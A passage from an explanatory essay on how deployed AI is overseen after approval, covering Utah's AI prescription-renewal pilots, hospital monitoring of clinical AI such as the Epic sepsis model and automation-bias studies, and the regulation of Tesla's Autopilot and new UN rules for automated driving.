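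Its other changes would bring doctors back where the risks are greatest. It recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding before every refill, see a doctor at about day 90, and then have a doctor's review twice a year. The recommendation does not mention ticagrelor, another anti-clotting drug on the list. *Healthcare AI*, an undated State of Utah slide deck for the licensing board, lists the removal of one drug, better continuity of care and clearer liability terms among the improvements made to the pilot.

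Relations with the Board have improved since April. Zach Boyd, who directs the Office, told Fierce Healthcare that the two now have a joint working group. The slides include a request for the Board's help in assessing about 40 new proposals and four possible long-term models of regulation. Under one of these models, an AI would train under FDA evaluation, pass through a state-monitored "digital residency", and then remain subject to enforcement by the licensing division, as doctors are. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania has argued for a similar licensing framework.

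### More pilots, and the question of the FDA

Utah started more pilots before the Doctronic pilot had finished. In March 2026 it signed a similar agreement with Legion Health for a limited set of psychiatric drugs, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. In October it added three more pilots, covering acne treatment, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported. All three could eventually run without human review, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*. Outside evaluators will study them.

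The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because the AI writes first prescriptions, again with three stages of doctors' review. Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received. Nolla is a new company with its own agreement, but the state's programme has moved from renewals to new prescriptions within a year. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) starts Nolla's 12 months at launch, whereas Doctronic's ran from signature. Its wording on patients' remedies is also narrower, preserving claims for physical harm under laws that the agreement does not waive.

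Utah was the only state to offer AI renewals when the scheme began, as Gizmodo reported, but others could follow. Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. In Congress, Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act of September 2025 would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years.

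Federal law could still stop the Utah program. States regulate the practice of medicine and the FDA regulates medical devices, and an AI that renews prescriptions seems to fall under both. Doctronic's executives consider their system part of medical practice and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The Utah agreement leaves federal law in force and makes the company responsible for any federal permits it needs. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

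The FDA may find that position harder to keep if the scheme reaches phase three. The American exemption for decision-support software depends on a professional who can check it, and most of Doctronic's renewals would then have no such professional. According to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025), a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025 would let an AI prescribe only if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it, so a waiver like Utah's would not be enough.

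## Hospitals: what happens to oversight after approval

Utah's agreement with Doctronic specifies how many AI renewals doctors must check in each phase. Federal law sets no comparable schedule for AI used in American hospitals, so oversight after installation depends mostly on the hospital. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals and found that 81% used AI in 2025. The share using generative AI rose from 32% to 77% in about a year, largely because hospitals adopted software that drafts notes from recorded consultations. Hospitals that used AI had applied it to an average of nine of the 16 uses listed in the survey.

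### Is anyone watching?

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live", but the review cannot establish that. A paper about launching a tool often ends at the launch and may omit routine checks. The sample is also small. If 22% of all deployments had a formal mechanism, a random sample of 12 would still have a 5% chance of including none of them.

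Surveys cover far more hospitals, though in less depth. The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals each year about their information technology, including predictive AI, which estimates, for example, a patient's risk of sepsis or readmission. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the association asks each hospital what proportion of these tools it has evaluated on its own data. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed two years of answers from 2,562 hospitals.

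| Hospitals with predictive AI that evaluated all or most of their models for | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Bias | 45% | 56.9% |
| Performance after installation | Not asked | 58.1% |

If hospitals that monitored only some of their models count too, the last figure rises to 79%. Another 18% didn't know whether they monitored.

These numbers probably overstate how much monitoring hospitals do. Usually the hospital's chief information officer fills in the form, and nobody checks the answers. "Monitoring" could mean comparing every alert with the final diagnosis, or glancing at a usage chart once a year. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, asserts that most clinical AI tools never get a systematic re-evaluation. That claim and the hospitals' answers can both be true if much of the monitoring they report is informal.

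Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8% in a year. These hospitals may not know whom to call when a model goes wrong.

A study of the 2023 survey, reported by the trade news site Healthcare Dive (2025), found that hospitals were more likely to test their models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models. Poorer hospitals therefore rely more on the maker's figures, even if their patients differ from those the maker used for testing.

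*A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* covers eight NHS radiotherapy departments, six of which used AI to outline the organs that radiation should avoid. Only two of the six reported auditing how they used it. One of those two had used three different AI products in three consecutive years, so its staff would have learned little about their current software from a single check when the first was installed.

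### Monitoring at the Mayo Clinic

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe what monitoring involves at the Mayo Clinic, a hospital group with plenty of money and engineers. Their team has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into practice, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. The first went into full use in November 2019, but the team began monitoring in earnest only in spring 2024.

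Automated alerts now warn staff every day about technical failures, such as a computer running out of memory. Each week the team looks at how often each algorithm ran, how often it failed, and whether the scans or patients have changed. Once a year it reviews each algorithm with the people who use it.

The weekly check showed that two algorithms had stopped running. In one case, staff had changed the text description attached to an MRI scan, so the images no longer reached the software. The team corrected the routing. In the other, changes to the hospital's computer systems had cut off a tool that outlines the prostate, and the team retired it because another model already did the job. Neither failure would have given a regulator a reason to reassess the product.

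The Mayo team knows less about the people who check the results. Radiologists formally accept, reject or send back the output of four algorithms, and imaging specialists correct the output of another four. Staff also look at the output of the other nine, but the system doesn't record a formal response. For those nine, the team can tell within a week if an algorithm has stopped running, but can't tell how often staff disagree with it.

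It has better evidence for three algorithms that outline organs or blood vessels, because it keeps the outlines that people have corrected. Comparing the corrected outlines with the originals shows what reviewers changed, but not which errors they missed.

When the software that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed, specialists had to outline the arteries by hand, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44. A hospital that has cut its staff to match the faster turnaround will find it hard to switch the software off, even though it has the power to do so.

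### What regulators hear

Regulators depend heavily on reports from makers and hospitals. For *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues searched the FDA's adverse-event database for the 823 AI devices cleared from 2010 to 2023 and found 943 reports. A handful of products accounted for nearly all of these reports, so most devices had none.

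That could mean the devices are safe, or that nobody connected the harm with the software, since a tumour that both the AI and the radiologist missed looks like any other missed tumour. Nash and colleagues think adverse-event reports are probably too rare to rely on when software reads X-rays alone. They add that such software would end the audits in which hospitals compare one radiologist's reading with another's, because no radiologist would do the first reading.

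Recalls are somewhat more informative because somebody has identified a fault. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were also more common among devices without clinical validation, which suggests that better evidence before authorisation would have prevented some of them.

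Few makers of healthcare AI seem to have planned to monitor their models for problems after deployment. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites research by Dolin and colleagues, who found such plans for only about 9% of FDA-approved models.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known monitoring failure involved a model the FDA had not reviewed. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, built the model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone had independently evaluated it.

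In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published such an evaluation, based on 38,455 hospital stays.

| | Patient had sepsis | Patient did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model gave an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| Model gave no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Epic's model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Its area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that if you randomly picked one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would give the first a higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Epic had reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83.

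Doctors and nurses had been using the model throughout but had not noticed the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge performance across a whole population. They could notice that many alerts were false, but the 1,709 missed patients produced no alerts, and finding them required a researcher with access to all the records.

In 2022 Epic released an overhauled version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Local training addresses one cause of the poor results, but not another problem that Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, found in the original model. It appeared to work well over a patient's entire stay, but did roughly no better than chance when they counted only the scores it gave before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently been picking up signs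 that doctors already suspected sepsis. A hospital that measured accuracy over the whole stay would have judged the tool useful, although it gave little warning that the doctors didn't already have.

*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the Epic model as one of four examples of an "accountability vacuum", in which nobody clearly has the job of monitoring and correcting a system. The description fits the model's history well, because the company sold it and the hospitals installed it, but academics checked it.

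### Does a doctor's review catch the errors?

Even if a hospital has someone check every AI output, the check may provide little oversight. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and thinks it is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's result could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overruling it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking a lawsuit if the AI is right. The doctor has the authority to disagree, but agreeing is easier and safer for the doctor.

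Wrong suggestions from an AI can strongly influence even very experienced radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 46%.

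Explaining a model's predictions to clinicians may not help much. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, some with predictions from a deliberately biased model. The biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce this drop, even when the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the disease.

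Doctors have similar trouble with language models. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six pieces of advice. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others.

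Twenty hours is more training than most hospital staff will get, so this result is discouraging for regulators who hope to deal with automation bias by making people aware of it. But because every doctor in the trial had the training, we can't tell whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

All three experiments used written cases or stored images, so the doctors' decisions had no consequences for real patients. The experiments also included far more errors than a good product would make. The high error rate could exaggerate the problem by giving doctors more chances to go wrong. It could also understate the problem, because people who see an error once a month may be less alert than people who see several in an afternoon.

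Human review can work well if a hospital concentrates it where the risk is greatest. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which enrolled more than 100,000 women, software sorted mammograms by risk. One radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest, while in the comparison group two radiologists read nearly all of them. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and required 44% fewer readings. Follow-up results published in 2026 showed no increase in cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. An increase would have suggested that the software had assigned too little review to some women who had cancer.

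Chatbots may need something similar. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws lessons from 350,000 AI coaching conversations held between therapy sessions, warns that clinicians who try to review every message will tire and make mistakes. Reading conversations haphazardly will probably miss important kinds of failure. The paper advises therapists to ask how a company selects conversations for review and whether the findings lead to changes in the system.

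### Can reviewers lose the skill they need?

Someone who relies on AI for long enough might become worse at the task, and then worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. The most-discussed evidence comes from four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 procedures.

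| | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be pure chance. It is harder to say whether AI caused it, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and other things may have changed over the period.

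The last row is a reason for caution, because doctors found adenomas less often even with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Trials have generally found that such software increases detection, so patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time for a doctor who has done 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. But the doctors may have become less vigilant while keeping their skill, and that would matter just as much to the patients.

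A better study would keep some doctors away from AI and follow both groups for a year or more. Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are already introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. A department could, for example, schedule some sessions without AI and record each doctor's detection rate. This would keep doctors in practice and show whether they were still good enough to overrule the software.

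### How long does it take to notice drift?

Suppose a hospital's X-ray software used to catch 90% of lung cancers and now catches 80%. To notice, the hospital needs enough patients with confirmed cancer to distinguish a real decline from bad luck. If p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one, the number of confirmed cases it needs is approximately

n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

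The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the hospital an 80% chance of detecting a decline of that size. For a decline from 0.9 to 0.8, the hospital needs 69 cases.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed cases needed | Time at 20 cases a month | Time at 5 cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 1 month | 4 months |
| 80% | 69 | 3½ months | 14 months |
| 85% | 253 | Nearly 13 months | More than 4 years |

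A large hospital would take three and a half months to collect enough cases to detect the fall to 80%. In that time the software would miss about 14 cancers, seven more than it would have missed without the fall. A small hospital might replace the software before collecting enough cases to judge it.

The true delay is longer, because the hospital needs the final diagnosis for every case. If the diagnoses take six months to arrive, the delay grows from three and a half months to nine and a half. Doctors follow up the cancers the software finds, so the hospital learns about those quickly, but it may never learn about some of the cancers the software missed. Suppose 100 patients have cancer and the software finds 80 of them. If the hospital learns about only half of the 20 missed cases, it will calculate a sensitivity of 80 out of 90, or 89%, which is almost exactly what the maker promised.

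Radiologists could look for missed cases by re-reading a random sample of films. But if 1% of patients have cancer, they would need to read about 6,900 films to find 69 cancers, which would take 230 hours at two minutes a film.

The hospital also has to decide how many false alarms it will tolerate. With 30 AI tools and a 5% false-alarm rate, each round of testing would produce one or two warnings about tools that were working normally. If staff investigate several of these and find nothing, they may start to ignore the warnings, as nurses do with an oversensitive bedside monitor.

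An average can also hide a decline. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose area under the curve was about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 within that period. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends breaking results down by patient group and equipment, and tracking other signs, such as how often doctors override the software and how many further investigations it causes.

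Signs like these and the Mayo Clinic's counts of how often its algorithms run are available within days. They can reveal a broken connection or a new scanner long before 69 diagnoses come in, although someone still has to find out why an override rate has changed.

There is little agreement on when to act on monitoring results. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, found 39 sources on monitoring methods. About a third were opinion pieces or narrative reviews, another third were simulations, and only one was a guideline. Two years later, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, still listed as an open question which measurements should trigger action when diagnoses are late or scarce.

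### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

If people often fail to catch errors and hospitals are slow to notice, requiring human oversight could do harm. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, made this argument about government algorithms in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that most people cannot do the oversight that the policies require. An agency that promises a person will check the results can justify using an algorithm it could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the person who was supposed to catch it is blamed instead of the vendor and the officials who chose the algorithm.

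The argument also applies to medicine. Toro-Tobon and colleagues write that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and attention. The Epic model is another example, because hospitals could say that a nurse or doctor assessed every alert, but those assessments did nothing for the patients who never triggered one.

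One reply is that oversight fails under conditions an organisation can change. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that overseers need the power to affect the outcome, enough knowledge of the system and the situation, enough control over their own behaviour, and the right intentions. The EU's AI Act already requires overseers to have authority and competence. In a hospital, the other two conditions mean that a radiologist needs enough time to concentrate and shouldn't have to fear a lawsuit every time they disagree with the system.

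The Swedish mammography trial supports this reply, since it organised radiologists' attention sensibly and got good results. The automation bias trials are harder to reconcile with it. In those trials, the radiologists had authority and the doctors in Pakistan had training, but many of them still followed bad advice. Meeting the conditions probably makes oversight more effective, but a hospital would have to measure the results to know by how much.

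Others respond to the problem of blame by dividing up responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the American Medical Association now assigns separate responsibilities to doctors, developers and healthcare organisations. Agyei proposes a similar division that covers a system's whole life, including who investigates incidents and who tells the patient. These proposals would make it harder to put all the responsibility on the last person who handled the case. But they are not law, and a doctors' association has an interest in sharing liability.

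Green proposes a stricter approval test. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then get a say. This would have stopped hospitals from relying on the Epic model without testing it. But like other approval tests, Green's can't predict how attentive staff will be years later, so it makes more sense to make hospitals pass it again at intervals.

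### Who pays for monitoring?

After an AI tool is approved, the hospital usually monitors it, if anyone does. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes surveillance and recalibration as essential but rarely funded, and even more rarely mandatory. The FDA can order studies of some higher-risk devices, and EU law will require hospitals to follow the maker's monitoring instructions, but neither provides money for staff.

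*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a team that ran an AI agent inside a live health record system while continuously collecting clinicians' feedback, technical data and costs. The paper presents this as proof that continuous governance is feasible, but notes that real examples remain rare. A typical hospital does not have the staff to build such an agent.

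Much of the cost of monitoring an AI tool doesn't depend on how many patients a hospital has. If monitoring costs $100,000 a year, a hospital that uses the tool on 50,000 patients pays $2 per patient, while one that uses it on 2,000 pays $50. Huang and colleagues call for targeted support for hospitals with fewer resources. Without that support, the smallest hospitals will either not use the tools or use them unmonitored.

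Makers could do the monitoring and include the cost in the price, as American hospitals have asked. They can fix the product and they see data from many customers, but they have little reason to look hard for faults in something they are selling. Professional bodies could also do the monitoring. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* describes Assess-AI, an American College of Radiology service that monitors how algorithms perform in real use.

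Pooling data would also shorten the wait for evidence. Ten small hospitals that each see five cancers a month would together reach 69 confirmed cases in about six weeks, while one alone would need 14 months. This works well if a bad software update affects all ten. If the software has deteriorated at only one of them, from 90% to 80%, the combined figure drops only to 89%, and that hospital would still have to find the problem itself.

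## Automated cars: type approval, attentive drivers and reports from the road

A hospital has few practical ways to tell whether a doctor is really checking an AI's output, but a car can monitor its driver the whole time it is moving. A sensor can detect hands on the steering wheel, a camera can follow the driver's eyes, and software can switch a feature off when attention lapses. Road regulators have therefore been able to require makers to design the product to keep its human supervisor alert, which medical regulators rarely do.

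### Approval before sale, or recall afterwards

Under European Union (2024) law, cars need type approval, which means a public authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the legal and technical requirements. Japan takes the same approach. Once a type is approved, the maker can build as many copies as it likes, and other countries that apply the same UN regulation accept the approval. A maker that changes something the authority approved has to apply for an extension of the approval.

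The United States does not require type approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and can then sell them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can later test the cars, investigate them and order a recall. It can do this even if a car meets every standard, because the law also covers defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety.

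This means the official check can start as late as the day a car enters service. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, which have no conventional steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified them as meeting all applicable standards. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit the same day into the data behind that certification, including how far Tesla had relied on its own judgment that some standards don't apply to such a car. In Europe, an authority would have had to settle that question before service began.

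Self-certification also lets a carmaker fix a fault quickly, because it can send new software to millions of cars without waiting for an authority's approval.

### Who has to watch the road

A driver-assistance system can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must supervise it throughout. This is Level 2 on the scale published by the standards body SAE. An automated driving system does all of the driving under stated conditions, so nobody in the car has to watch the road while it is on. Some automated cars still need a "fallback user", a person who can take over when prompted, while others carry only passengers.

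In countries that use type approval, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver assistance. It leaves responsibility with the driver and requires the car to monitor whether the driver is still engaged. The regulation comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where governments negotiate vehicle rules.

The better driver assistance works, the less reason drivers see to keep watching, much as clinicians come to accept software that is usually right. When the system makes a mistake on a motorway, the driver may have only a few seconds to notice it.

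### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla describes it as a Level 2 system and tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and their attention on the road. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer on.

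The agency eventually reviewed 956 crashes initially alleged to have happened with Autopilot in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) excludes 377 of them because another driver was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on or had nothing to do with the crash, or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of those crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

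Investigators had enough data on 109 frontal crashes to work out how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. A driver needs roughly t = r + v/(2a) seconds to stop short of a stationary object, where r is reaction time, v is speed and a is how hard the car brakes. At 70 mph (31 metres per second), with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, t is about 3.7 seconds.

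| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | What an attentive driver could have done at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | Stopped with plenty of room |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | Stopped |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | Stopped if there were at least 3.7 seconds, otherwise slowed down |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | Braked a little or steered away |

A driver who needs three more seconds to look up and understand the situation needs 6.7 seconds in total, more than many of these drivers had. In a wider group of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

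The most damaging finding for Tesla was that the drivers had crashed while meeting its own criteria for an engaged driver. A sensor can detect a hand on the wheel while the driver is reading a phone. NHTSA also criticised a design that discouraged people from helping to steer. If a driver adjusted the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then Autosteer switched off, whereas the rival systems the agency tested paused and resumed by themselves. In 111 crashes, drivers appeared to have switched off Autosteer without realising it. The agency also objected to the name "Autopilot", since rivals used more modest words such as "assist".

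NHTSA's crash sample is biased because it leaves out the many crashes that attentive drivers avoided. It therefore can't show how often Autopilot users look away or whether they crash more than other drivers. Tesla's records weren't enough to establish the crash rate either, because the company mostly learned of crashes in which airbags or similar devices had fired, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police.

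Comparing makers by the number of reports would have been unfair to Tesla, because its cars can send crash data automatically while most of its rivals wait for customers to report a crash. NHTSA says it looked at the circumstances of crashes and at rival designs rather than simply comparing crash rates. It concluded that Tesla was an industry outlier because it combined weak checks on drivers with a system they could use very freely. That is good evidence of a design fault, but it does not measure how much inattention the design caused.

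### The recall and the doubts about it

Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but filed a recall on 12 December 2023 for 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla with Autopilot. The remedy was a software update that, depending on a car's hardware, made visual alerts more prominent and Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. The update also added checks when drivers switched Autosteer on, used it away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose the use of Autosteer.

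The recall made Tesla responsible for keeping drivers attentive, which it had treated as the driver's job. Its instructions already told drivers to pay attention, but NHTSA found that the car did too little to make sure they did. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires less of makers on this point, only that they enable the people overseeing a system to stay aware of automation bias.

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives several reasons. The agency had identified 20 crashes involving updated cars, and its preliminary tests had raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also sent out other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why they weren't part of the recall.

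The following month, the agency wrote to Tesla that with the camera obscured, testers could not find a difference between old and updated cars in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). This is stronger evidence than the 20 crashes, which can't show whether the update helped unless we know how far the updated cars had driven.

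More than two and a half years later, NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, almost 99% of those recalled, had received the remedy by January 2026. That figure only measures installation. A better test of the remedy would compare how long drivers looked away from the road in the same cars before and after the update.

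### When watching is the job

Professional drivers can stop paying attention too. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A safety driver was at the wheel to take over if the automated system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the driver had not been monitoring the road because she was looking at her phone.

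The investigators also blamed Uber's supervision of its operators. The company had stopped putting a second person in its test cars, and it could check operators' behavior afterwards but rarely did.

### The new UN rules: a safety case and reports from the road

Automated driving removes the need for constant attention from a driver, so regulators need other evidence that the car is safe. The UN forum adopted rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the rules do not cover driver assistance.

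The forum produced two closely related texts, one for each approval tradition. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval. It is not yet in force, although *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) expected it to be within about a month of the vote. A notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object, so the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

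Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a different group of countries, including the United States. These countries can adopt all or part of it through their own procedures. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) describes a process in which a country that decides it cannot do so must give written reasons.

Both texts require a system to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The maker has to show this in a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a type approval authority reviews the safety case under the UN regulation, and a designated assessor may review it under the global technical regulation.

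For example, a maker might claim that its car always slows for a stationary fire engine. The maker could argue that the sensors detect one from far enough away, and support this with simulations, track tests and drives on public roads. If a city then fits its fire engines with new lights and cars begin to brake late, reports from the road would contradict the claim.

The maker also needs a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding risks, assigning responsibility for them and learning from failures. Authorities audit these procedures, which must cover the driving system's whole life. Vehicles must record safety-related data, and makers must monitor performance after sale and report on it. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026),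 a record of the negotiations.

A test before sale is not enough, because it would have to cover too many miles. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, used in the section on Utah for prescription renewals, a system would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower than that. A hundred test cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take more than 11 years to drive that far, and the maker would have changed the software many times by then.

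Regulators therefore want to track warning signs such as near misses. In research the European Commission presented in October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.883. The data included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, but they came from human drivers. An automated system may fail in ways that following distance doesn't reveal.

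Proposed guidance listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have carmakers evaluate their own safety management as well as their cars. This evaluation could reveal that a company collects reports of late braking but never investigates them.

Frequent updates are a problem for this system too. The Netherlands has proposed that authorities audit how a company develops, tests and changes its AI, so that the company doesn't need a new approval for each model update. This is similar to the FDA's change plans.

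### Drivers who have to take over

Human attention still matters in automated cars that can hand control back. The draft that went out for comment in January 2026 required such a car to check continuously that the fallback user was awake and correctly seated, but someone absorbed in a film could pass both checks.

In September and October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, proposed stricter rules, which are not part of the adopted rules. The car would stop any film the user was watching when the handover began, and the user would have to look at the relevant parts of the road, be in a position to operate the controls and respond appropriately. If the user wasn't suitably engaged in time, the car would cancel the handover and enter a safer state, such as a stop.

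### Help from a distance

Cars without a driver often have human help from a control centre. Britain has suggested sorting it into four categories for the UN rules.

| Type of remote support | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Termination | Disables the automated driving feature until someone lifts the ban |
| Fleet management | Observes the cars without driving them |
| Assistance | Gives the system information while it continues to drive |
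| Driving | Drives the car from a distance |

*Automated vehicle safety reforms*, from Australia's National Transport Commission, gives examples of remote assistance, such as plotting a route around an obstacle or assessing a route that the system suggests. The assistant usually becomes involved when the car meets a situation it can't manage, so remote assistance is a poor safeguard against mistakes the system doesn't recognise, such as failing to detect a pedestrian.

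The number of assistants also matters. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help once every five hours and each request takes three minutes to handle. On average, that keeps ten assistants busy. If a power cut then disables the traffic lights and every car asks for help at once, the same ten people need five hours to answer them all. Britain wants the next round of UN talks to consider what a car must do when expected support doesn't arrive.

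### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a second approval after type approval. Before a car can count as self-driving in Great Britain, the government must authorise it as able to drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. A named company, the authorised self-driving entity, is then responsible for how it drives. A person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the car's driving while the feature is on, but must take over when the car issues a valid request to do so. If a car has no such person, a licensed operator must oversee its journeys.

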